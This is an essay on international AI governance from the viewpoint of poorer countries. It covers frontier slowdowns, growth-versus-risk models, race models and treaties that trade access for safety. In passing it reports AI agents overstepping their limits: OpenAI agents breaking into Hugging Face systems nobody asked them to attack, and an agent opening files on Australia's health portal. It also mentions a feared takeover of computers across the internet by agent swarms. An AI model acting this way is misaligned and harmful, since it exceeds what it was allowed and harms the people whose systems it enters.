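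Even an excellent national team would do very little to reduce p₀, the background risk of catastrophe. It could reject a bad diagnostic tool or investigate an intrusion, but it couldn't inspect a laboratory in California or delay a release there. Dennis and colleagues suggest "sharing governance" as a further kind of benefit-sharing, in which poorer countries help decide how companies develop advanced AI. They cite a UN count of seven major international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

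## Whether poorer states gain or lose from a slower frontier

One proposal would satisfy both demands by spreading existing AI systems as widely as possible and slowing the development of more dangerous ones. A clinic in Malawi would get better tools, while the risk that foreign laboratories impose on its patients would grow more slowly or shrink. In the toy model, the benefits of access (b and d) would rise and the background risk (p₀) would fall. But a slowdown would also delay any benefits from later systems, and poor countries have a great deal to gain from new medicines and faster growth.

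### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did the same on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), for two reasons. The first is that AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which he thinks has sped up progress drastically since about the summer. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the whole internet.

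Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments, including authoritarian ones, to coordinate as far as they can. He doesn't want companies to stop training models. In 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

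Mint's *Why are AI pioneers suddenly calling to slow down the race?* reports that the heads of OpenAI and xAI echoed his concerns. Sceptics suspected that large companies wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out. The warnings could be true even if the sceptics are right, but a country with young AI companies has reason to read the proposed rules closely.

In November, Amodei outlined a law that would include speed limits, though he still rejected a pause (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic had by then delayed some training (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to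 pace the frontier*, 2026). Six generations of models would add only 84 days of waiting in total.

Others want a much longer slowdown. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

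A slowdown of many years could do a lot of harm to a poor country such as Malawi. Anthropic's 14-day wait would do almost none, because it restricts only the company's own research and hospitals could use a new model in the meantime.

### What developing countries said

Around the time Amodei published his September essay, the leaders of BRICS, a group of eleven countries that includes India, China, Brazil, South Africa and Ethiopia, issued a declaration in New Delhi. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* (2026) discusses the two together. The leaders saw "immense opportunity" in AI and wanted its resources to be more accessible. They mentioned safety and risk but proposed no restraint on frontier development, an omission Mithun MK (2026) criticised in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*. China then rejected the American calls to slow down (Abdullahi,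 2026, *China Fires Back at AI Slowdown Proposal Ahead of Trump-Xi Meeting*). But China is itself a frontier power, so its position is weak evidence of what Ethiopia wants.

Officials at India's IT ministry said on 21 September that India has no reason to pause its research because it is not at the frontier, and that the problem lies with frontier models, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). This position fits the proposal to spread existing systems and slow the frontier fairly well, because it gives no reason why American companies shouldn't slow down. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) also thought that India's more immediate concern was wider adoption and managing its consequences.

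South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, came closest to making both demands at once. In his *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth*, he told the BRICS summit that he agreed with Amodei that AI companies should be subject to outside checks and government authority. He proposed an international mechanism for evaluating AI, with compulsory reporting of serious incidents and stronger safeguards as capabilities grow. iAfrica's *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI* notes that the proposal also included investment in developing countries' own AI capacity. He said that technology must never move beyond people's capacity to understand and control it. Taken literally, that would require developers to slow down whenever understanding fell behind.

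South Africa might struggle to staff such a mechanism. In April it withdrew its draft AI policy because the reference list contained invented academic papers.

The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* reported that 128 delegations talked about AI in the UN's annual debate later in September, up from five delegations four years earlier. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo objected to a world in which developing countries merely use other people's technology and receive other people's rules. Belize's prime minister warned that badly governed AI could expose critical systems and leave countries dependent. Both were asking for a share in the decisions, not for a faster or slower frontier.

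Surveys suggest that people in poorer countries are generally more favourable to AI. A 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of some 48,000 people in 47 countries found that about three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced ones. But income explains only part of the difference. The Pew Research Center found the same year that about half of adults in both the United States and Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16% in rich South Korea. People who like using a chatbot may also still want its developer to be careful with the next model.

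### How much risk faster growth can justify

The economist Charles Jones offers a way to think about what poor people might reasonably risk. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as society runs it. Each year of running it also carries a chance r that everyone dies. Society should run it for another year as long as

v(c) < g/r

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side grows as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them.

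Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v(c) is roughly 6. He then tries two values of r, both of which he says he made up. If g is 10% and r is 1%, then g/r is 10, and society should run the AI until v(c) has risen from 6 to 10. If r is 2%, then g/r is 5, which is already below v(c), so society should never start.

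How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how utility, a measure of how good life is, rises with consumption. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one in three chance that everyone died. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption would have grown by 57%, with a 4% chance that everyone died.

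Jones notes that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble for much higher living standards. A simplified example shows why. Let a person's utility be

u(c) = 2 − 1/c

and let death count as zero. A poorer person has c = 1 and a richer person has c = 20, which might stand for $2,000 and $40,000 a year. Each can take a gamble that doubles their consumption if they survive. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p) × u(after) is greater than u(before), where p is the risk of death.

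| | Utility before | Utility after doubling | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer person (c = 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Richer person (c = 20) | 1.95 | 1.975 | 1.3% |

The poorer person would accept a risk about 26 times as large. But if the richer person's consumption doubles while the poorer person's rises by only 1.3%, the highest risk the poorer person should accept is also 1.3%, and poverty no longer makes a difference.

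These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the utility function. With a logarithmic function set to match Jones's value of life in the United States, the poorer person would accept a risk of about 19% for a doubling and the richer one about 10%. Jones's version of the function in the example is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, where average American consumption is 1. He built it to study Americans, and it implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, which is absurd as a claim about most people in low-income countries. A poorer person has more reason to take a risk for the same proportional gain under either function, but 33% is not a reliable estimate of the risk that Malawians would accept.

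A government could use this argument to oppose a slowdown, because poverty can justify taking more risk for growth. But the argument works only if the growth reaches the people who bear the risk. In Jones's model, the people who face extinction are the same people who get richer, whereas a farmer in Malawi faces the whole risk and may get very little of the growth. The Straits Times reported that the IMF estimated in July that AI could enlarge sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4% over a decade under the right circumstances. In the example, a 4% rise would justify a risk of 3.7%. If existing systems could provide three-quarters of that rise, the remainder would justify a risk of only 0.9%.

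Accepting a risk in return for growth also wouldn't mean consenting to the same risk without the growth. A poor man who takes a dangerous mining job for good wages doesn't give the mine's owner permission to endanger the next village without compensation.

### What a delay would cost

Amodei himself stresses the case against delay. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In February he told an audience in New Delhi that the benefits might be even bigger in the Global South, and wondered whether India's economy could grow by 20 or 25% a year, according to Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026). If India could grow at 20%, two more years at 7% would leave its income about a fifth lower than it could have been. Amodei admitted that such growth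 sounds absurd, and he sells AI in India, but the loss from delay would be large even if he were only half right.

Better health may matter more than higher income. Jones also considers a one-off gamble on an AI that permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. With the more cautious kind of utility function, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%. Without better health, even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.1%. This is because extra money matters less as people get richer, while years of life gained directly offset years of life lost. Poor countries, where many people die young, could therefore have a strong reason to want medical progress quickly.

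The same comparison works for a slowdown. Suppose a future model would lead to a malaria treatment that saves 300,000 people a year, and a slowdown delays it by two years. The delay would lead to 600,000 more deaths from malaria. If the slowdown also lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people by more than 0.6 percentage points, it would save more lives than it lost, on average. If the catastrophe would kill everybody, a reduction of less than 0.01 percentage points would be enough.

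Malawi's government might calculate differently. If 3,000 of the people saved each year were Malawians, the delay would cost it 6,000 lives. Malawi has about 22 million people, so its share of 100 million deaths spread evenly around the world would be about 270,000. The slowdown would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 2.2 percentage points before it saved more Malawians than it cost. For human extinction, the figure would be about 0.03 points. So a poor country's interest in a slowdown depends a lot on whether the danger is a terrible disaster or the end of humanity. (Apart from the population, these numbers are invented.)

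But this calculation assumes that the treatment would reach people as soon as the model existed, and often it wouldn't. Imagine a health service that can introduce one new vaccine every three years and already has three waiting. A fourth vaccine that arrived two years late would still have to wait, so no child would get it any later. New seeds also need several seasons of field trials. AI might shorten some of these delays, but a faster frontier does little for a clinic that has no electricity to keep vaccines cold.

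The World Bank advises poor countries to adapt existing models, reasoning that their main gains lie in adopting what already exists. The Straits Times reported that the Bank also said AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade, given quick action on power, connectivity and skills. None of these requires a more capable model. The Irish Times found that BRICS countries were mainly interested in applying AI to areas such as farming, manufacturing and health care.

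A slower frontier would also help institutions that adapt slowly. A ministry that installs security patches slowly gains more from a year without a jump in attackers' abilities than a bank that installs them quickly. A school system that has to retrain its teachers would also benefit from the extra time.

Most low-income countries would probably lose little from a slowdown of a year or two, because they haven't yet put many existing systems to use. India, which adopts new models quickly and has a big software industry, would lose more. Losses would also grow steeply the longer the slowdown lasted. After ten or fifteen years, even a poor country might have adopted most of what was useful in today's systems and be waiting for better ones.

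Jones's model can't show how long a slowdown should last, because it treats the risk as fixed. He acknowledges that safety work might reduce the risk, and that it could be best to wait for it to do so. A blog post, *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, adds the option of a pause to the model. After its author corrected a coding error in 2025, the results showed that a pause was best under some assumptions.

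### Whether existing systems would stay cheap and available

Even a short slowdown could hurt poor countries if it made today's systems scarcer or more expensive. Mint wrote that an American slowdown might not affect India directly for now, unless it restricted access to AI. India had already asked the United States in June for protection against abrupt cut-offs, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). Washington offered assurances for "trusted partners", but it is unclear whether that includes poorer countries such as Malawi.

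Open-weight models would remain available if the frontier slowed, but access to hosted models is less certain. Companies usually retire old models to free chips for new ones, so they might keep old models longer if they had fewer new ones to offer. Rivals would also have time to match the leading models, and competition between similar products tends to lower prices. But a company with nothing new to sell might charge more for its existing models.

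AI prices have fallen largely because researchers have found ways to get the same performance from fewer or cheaper chips. Suppose a diagnostic service costs $1,000 a year and a clinic can pay $250. If the price halves every year, the clinic can afford the service in two years. If a slowdown makes each halving take two years, the clinic has to wait four, even though the service never needed a frontier model. A slowdown that limited only the largest training runs would have little effect on the clinic's wait, but restricting efficiency research would lengthen it. However, many of the methods that make a clinic's model cheaper also make a dangerous model cheaper to train.

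The plan Amodei proposes has another drawback for poor countries. He wants any global slowdown, at least in the near term, to be one that "protects the lead of the US and its allies". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he therefore supports tighter restrictions on China's supply of chips and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger one's answers. If these measures worked, they would slow some of the Chinese companies whose open-weight models poor countries can download for free. That might also make everyone safer, given the dangers of open weights, but poor countries would bear much of the loss.

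Mithun MK wants India to argue for a temporary and verifiable pause, but says it mustn't become a way for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead. Whether a pause would preserve that lead depends on whether the rules limit how fast models improve or how capable they can become. Suppose a leading developer's models score 100 on a capability scale and an Indian developer's score 60, and both improve by 20 points a year. A speed limit of 10 points a year for everyone would keep India 40 points behind for as long as it lasted. A ceiling of 110 would stop the leader after six months, and the Indian developer would reach the same level two years later. Mithun MK's proposal is closer to a ceiling, since he wants governments to agree on capability levels that trigger further tests or a temporary halt.

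A ceiling on AI capabilities would also let more developers reach the highest level allowed, so it would have to be low enough to be safe even if many of them did. But it would give India and others room to catch up without anyone building something more dangerous, whereas agreeing to a speed limit would mean accepting that they would always be behind.

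## Trading access for safety commitments

A ceiling on AI capabilities would hold only if countries still below it promised not to exceed it, and they would want something in return. Several researchers have proposed a bargain in which a state accepts safety rules and agrees not to spread dangerous systems in exchange for chips, models or money. In principle, this meets both of developing states' demands, but whether it does so in practice depends largely on who has to follow the rules.

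### Who would give what

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes three commitments for a coalition of states. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. The states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. Members would also jointly keep high-risk systems from outsiders, mainly through export controls. Recipients would help design the benefits, which might be cheaper access to models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training or cash.

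O'Keefe warns that under his scheme a state could collect chips or model weights and then leave with them. The benefits therefore have to be ones that a member can't misuse after breaking its commitments, such as hosted access and yearly payments rather than a stockpile of chips.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or build advanced systems and distribute them where the market doesn't. It would be modelled partly on Gavi, which buys vaccines in bulk for poor countries. More speculatively, they suggest offering membership to states that agree to stricter regulation or to limits on military AI. They doubt that the Collaborative would be the best way to help poor countries, whose problems are much more fundamental than a lack of access.

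*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes chips as the reward for safety commitments. An International AI Agency would certify how each country regulates frontier AI, and the parties to a Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to certified countries. These chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that lost its certificate would soon fall behind.

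The fourth proposal, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), combines sharing AI's economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a workshop behind the proposal produced more specific ideas, including shared datasets and models, patent pools that poorer countries could use, and a review of AI's harms and benefits led by those countries. The workshop summary does not mention an inspector or a penalty for noncompliance.

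| Proposal | What a recipient promises | What it gets | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Safety rules at home; help in keeping risky systems from non-members | Model access, computing, training or cash | International inspectors, other members, powerful states' intelligence services | Expulsion; no frontier hardware or software |
| Ho and colleagues | Possibly stricter regulation or limits on military AI | Suitable models, training and infrastructure | A separate governance organisation | Probably loss of membership |
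| Belfield | Certified regulation of frontier AI; chip tracking | Permission to buy advanced chips in bulk | The International AI Agency, eventually by auditing data centres | No advanced chips until it complies |
| Adan and colleagues | Non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities | Money, technology and skills | No inspector named in the workshop summary | No penalty named there |

Signing or refusing Belfield's bargain would make little difference to Malawi, because it would leave small amounts of computing unrestricted and Malawi can't afford large amounts. The bargain might matter a great deal to India or Brazil. O'Keefe's proposed cash and model access would suit poorer states better, but would cost donors more.

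### How sharing can slow a race, and how it can speed one up

Developers might also have a selfish reason to share. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by being less careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and adds a promise to give away part of the winnings.

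Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety slows it by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster.

Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team is just as happy for a rival to win if e is 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

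When the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety level is

s = Δ/e if Δ is less than e, and s = 1 otherwise

where Δ (delta) is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best. Suppose that Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it a payoff of almost 0.2. If it stays behind, it gets 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.2, so it has no reason to try. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by gambling. A leader can therefore afford more safety when its lead is bigger or when its rival minds losing less.

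Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the risk of disaster is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is less than e

and otherwise

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

With μ set at 2, the formula gives these risks:

| Number of teams | Risk if e = 1 | Risk if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 23% |
| 3 | 53% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 65% |

The risk levels mean little because the values of μ and e are invented. But for any values where the risk isn't already zero, adding teams or increasing enmity makes a disaster more likely.

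Bova and colleagues suppose that all teams promise a share τ (tau) of the prize to good causes. Let w run from 0, if a team values the donation as much as winning the money itself, to 1, if the donation is worth nothing to it. Enmity then shrinks from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

If three teams with an enmity of 1 promise half the prize and w is 0, enmity falls to 0.5 and the risk falls from 53% to 32%. If w is 0.4, the risk falls to 38%. If w is 1, the risk stays at 53%, because the promise reduces the value of winning and the value of losing in the same proportion. So a company that doesn't value clinics in Malawi would race just as hard after promising them half its profits.

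A full pledge would benefit teams that care even a little about the donated prize, though. Without any pledge, each of the three teams has a one in three chance of winning, and there is a 47% chance that the winner is safe, so the race is worth about 16% of the prize to each team. If all three pledge the whole prize, none has a reason to hurry, and the winner is completely safe. Each team is then better off if it values the donated prize at more than 16% of the value of keeping it.

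The pledge would take effect only if every competitor signed. The winner would also have to honour it, and a company with an enormously powerful AI might be hard to sue.

Adding competitors can cancel the reduction in risk from sharing. In the best case, where w is 0, sharing half the prize offsets the addition of three teams to the original three, since the risk is 50% with six teams, compared with 53% for three teams without sharing. A seventh team raises it to 55%. This is a reason to prefer benefits such as cash for hospitals, which don't create new frontier developers, to providing enough chips and know-how to train a leading model, which might.

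The model is highly simplified. It has one race with one winner, no government can intervene, and people outside the race have no say, although they would share in the disaster. Its teams differ in ability but not in how much they fear a disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries. Several of the projects belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns.

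Later models support the result about the number of teams more clearly than the one about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed. *Racing to the Precipice* found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. But in a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. Inspectors who reported dangers without revealing who was ahead might avoid both problems.

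### What the nuclear bargain delivered

O'Keefe and Belfield borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while every other member renounces them. In return, Article IV affirms the right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls on members to help others develop it where they can. Article VI commits all members to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses.

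Most states that renounced nuclear weapons have kept that commitment. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. The treaty was one reason, along with alliances and the cost of a weapons programme.

Members have received some of the peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA helps poorer countries with radiotherapy, crop breeding and pest control. But only about 30 countries have nuclear power stations, and few of them are poor, because a country with the right to buy a reactor still has to pay for it. O'Keefe acknowledges that people in the Global South feel such programmes have fallen short.

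Disarmament is the promise that non-nuclear states complain about most. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly because Washington and Moscow agreed on cuts at the end of the Cold War. But all five recognised nuclear states are modernising their arsenals. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty to ban nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

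States that had renounced nuclear weapons had a different grievance over India, which got much of the same nuclear trade without renouncing them. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters nevertheless exempted India from their usual restrictions in 2008. India's 1974 test is also an example of the defection O'Keefe worries about.

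AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that matter to a government deciding whether to sign a treaty that trades access for safety commitments. Inspectors can measure a country's uranium, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. Reactor fuel needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb, whereas a model that repairs a hospital's software can immediately be used to attack it. Dangerous models also keep getting cheaper to train. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, through better methods and cheaper chips. If that continued, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and a treaty that covered only the most expensive training runs would no longer apply to it.

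Inspection rules may also take too long to negotiate. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model rules for inspections, but Amodei expects dangerous swarms of AI agents within 6 to 12 months.

The largest difference concerns Article VI. A country can own nuclear weapons for decades without using them or having a fatal accident, but building ever more capable frontier AI systems may itself cause a catastrophe. A treaty that kept frontier AI in two countries could therefore prevent its spread yet leave most of the background risk in place. An AI counterpart to Article VI would have to reduce more of the risk than the original does, and Article VI has the poorest record of the nuclear treaty's articles.

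### What developing states have to bargain with

Countries such as Sweden once had nuclear weapons programmes, so their renunciation was worth something to the existing nuclear powers. Most developing states, by contrast, couldn't build a frontier model. In the race model with an enmity of 1, persuading a sixth team to stay out lowers the risk from 72% to 67%, but persuading Malawi to stay out wouldn't lower it, because Malawi wasn't going to enter the race. India's restraint is worth more than Malawi's, and its value may increase as India's industry grows.

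Even a small state can promise not to become what Belfield calls a "compute haven", a place where companies go to escape the rules, much as they use tax havens to escape taxes. If every other country enforces the rules, one that doesn't can do a lot of damage, whatever its size. The American rule of November 2026 suggests that such a promise has some value, since the United States went to considerable trouble over chips passing through Malaysia and Thailand. But it responded with restrictions rather than an offer, so a state that advertises its value as a loophole may face restrictions too.

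Minerals give a few countries some power. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and when it suspended exports in February 2025, the price roughly doubled by the autumn. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries, and other countries refine most of it. China has more leverage with rare earths than a country can usually get from mining alone, because it refines them too. Its threat in October 2025 to restrict exports helped persuade Washington to suspend some of its own export controls.

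Data centre sites have mattered for rich states with spare energy and money. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to keep working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in computing. It also named Brazil among the partners to court. Sixteen months later, the US government included Brazil among the five countries subject to its new licence requirement.

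Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, think India might be able to use its market, then OpenAI's second largest, to demand access on its own terms and on behalf of other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised Washington to treat India more favourably than the Diffusion Rule had. This is evidence that American advisers take India's leverage seriously, but not that India has used it to win anything for a country like Malawi.

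Non-nuclear states have used their votes to win a promise at least once. In 1995 they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently, and as part of the package the nuclear states promised to conclude a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished the text on time, but thirty years later the ban still isn't in force, partly because the United States and China never ratified it. Because the extension was permanent, the non-nuclear states could not respond by refusing to renew the treaty. Developing states would do better to accept AI commitments for five years at a time and renew them only if the other side has kept its promises.

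Perhaps the most encouraging precedent comes from influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu virus with the World Health Organization (WHO), complaining that companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians couldn't afford. Four years later the WHO's members agreed on a system in which vaccine makers contribute money and promise part of their output in a pandemic. Rich countries needed Indonesia's samples and couldn't easily get them elsewhere, but withholding them left the world less able to track a dangerous virus. Wiaterek and Snoeij say that global health agreements usually fail to bring poorer countries the promised benefits, so Indonesia's success is probably an exception.

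In AI, the nearest equivalents to virus samples may be local-language data, health records and reports of what goes wrong when people use a model in Lilongwe. Withholding those reports would do the same harm as withholding the samples. The language data and health records are better to bargain with, provided the people they describe get some protection and some of the benefit.

### When conditions become coercion

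Any state that can't do without AI will find it hard to refuse conditions on access. The Carnegie Endowment advises Washington to use chips "as leverage to cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states", and such deals could include almost any condition. For example, a supplier might first use a treaty to require secure data centres and later demand support in UN votes.

Whether such a deal is a threat or an offer depends on what the state would have had without it. If a Malawian hospital can already buy access to a model, and the treaty's members cut it off until Malawi signs, that is a threat. If they offer the hospital free access on top of what it could already buy, that is an offer, and Malawi is no worse off for refusing. Part of Belfield's defence of his plan is similar, since American export controls already exist and his agreement would give states a way out of them. This is a fair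 point for states now under such controls, but it is less convincing for a country like Ghana, which can generally buy chips without a licence.

The content of the conditions also matters. Requiring data centres to protect model weights from theft reduces a danger to everyone, including the recipient, whereas forbidding a country to catch up with the United States in computing mainly serves the United States. As in the race model, though, the two aims are sometimes hard to separate. A useful check is whether the donor would accept the same condition at home.

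The second objection is that promised access can disappear, as it did for foreign users in June 2026. Rich states have the same worry. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Agentic inequality*, researchers told British MPs that the UK couldn't count on keeping access to the most advanced systems. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from T7, a network of think tanks that advises the G7, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible" and proposes binding access rights and clauses that guarantee continuity.

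O'Keefe wants benefits that a recipient can't keep after breaking the rules, but recipients want to be sure that the donor won't take them back. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop working unless somebody kept renewing an electronic certificate. These chips would address smuggling, but they would also let whoever issues the certificates switch off a country's computers.

A sensible compromise would treat benefits differently according to their danger. Donors could pay for power lines, engineers' training and language data in advance, since these add little risk and help a country whatever happens later. They could keep the power to withdraw the most capable models, with an independent panel deciding whether the recipient had broken the rules. A donor that withdrew a model for any other reason would owe compensation, which it could deposit with a third party at the start.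 The recipient would still lose the model, but withdrawing it would cost the donor money.

The third objection is that the bargain binds the wrong people. Malawi promises restraint it would have shown anyway, while companies in California continue as before. This isn't quite fair to O'Keefe or Belfield, because both would have the leading states regulate their own developers first. But the penalty for breaking the rules is losing access to chips. That works against India or Brazil, but nobody can use it against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. O'Keefe also worries that governments might regulate their national champions too lightly, and that regulating AI a government builds for itself would be even harder.

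### Terms that would bind developers

In the toy model, access was worth 5 to each state, while the 2% background risk left each state 20 worse off. Lowering that risk to 1.5% would also be worth 5. A bloc with little bargaining power should therefore use some of it to seek safety duties for developers, even if that means accepting fewer chips.

The easiest duty to agree on may be to report incidents promptly. It took about three months for Australia to learn that an AI agent had opened files on its health portal. Within a few months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed on a convention that requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. A similar convention for AI could give a developer 72 hours to tell the affected government which systems its agent entered, what it read or changed, and how to stop it. A poor country would need an office that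 could act on such a warning even at weekends, which is another reason to fund incident-response teams.

Outside evaluation would do more to prevent harm. Belfield sets out a sequence in which companies first notify a government before a frontier training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need a regulator's approval both to start training and to release the model. Outsiders would test the model during and after training, because a dangerous model can be stolen before its release.

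But developers owe these duties to their own governments. The outside evaluators Amodei proposes would not answer to anyone in Ghana either. A treaty could require that all members see the evaluators' results, except details that would help an attacker, and that some evaluators come from developing states. Those evaluators might test for different things, such as whether a model that refuses dangerous requests in English also refuses them in Hausa. The Oxford workshop's proposed review of AI in use would add evidence of harms that laboratory tests missed.

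Liability would make developers pay for damage abroad. Suppose a company's AI agents have a 1% chance each year of doing $2 billion of damage in countries where nobody can sue it. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year and halves that chance would prevent $10 million of damage a year on average. The company has no financial reason to buy the safeguard unless it has to pay for the damage.

Space law offers a precedent in a 1972 convention that makes a state liable for damage on the ground from objects it launches, whether or not anyone was careless. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and eventually got C$3 million. Under a similar rule for AI, if a US company's agent caused damage in Ghana, Ghana could claim from the US government, which could then recover the money from the company. Claimants would still have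 to show whose agent did the damage, so developers would need to keep records and make their agents identifiable.

Liability is no use against the worst outcomes, since no company could pay compensation for 100 million deaths. Preventing those outcomes would require developers to accept limits on what they build. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting dangerous advances in AI while people keep using today's safe applications. Of these bargains, it would require the most of developers and take the least away from a clinic in Malawi, although a long halt would delay new medicines there too.

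Existing commitments fall far short of this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that many initiatives rely on voluntary promises or broad principles. Six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It provides for internal controls and an external auditor, but no court can enforce it, and no developing state is a party to it.

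Developing states could put some pressure on companies without waiting for the US government. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could restrict imports of AI from countries that an international body hasn't certified, much as they keep out aircraft from countries that fail aviation standards. Ghana would mostly hurt itself by doing this alone, but a large group that included India might influence developers. Its chances would be better if it started with government contracts and asked only for incident reports and shared test results, since providing these would cost a company far less than losing the business.
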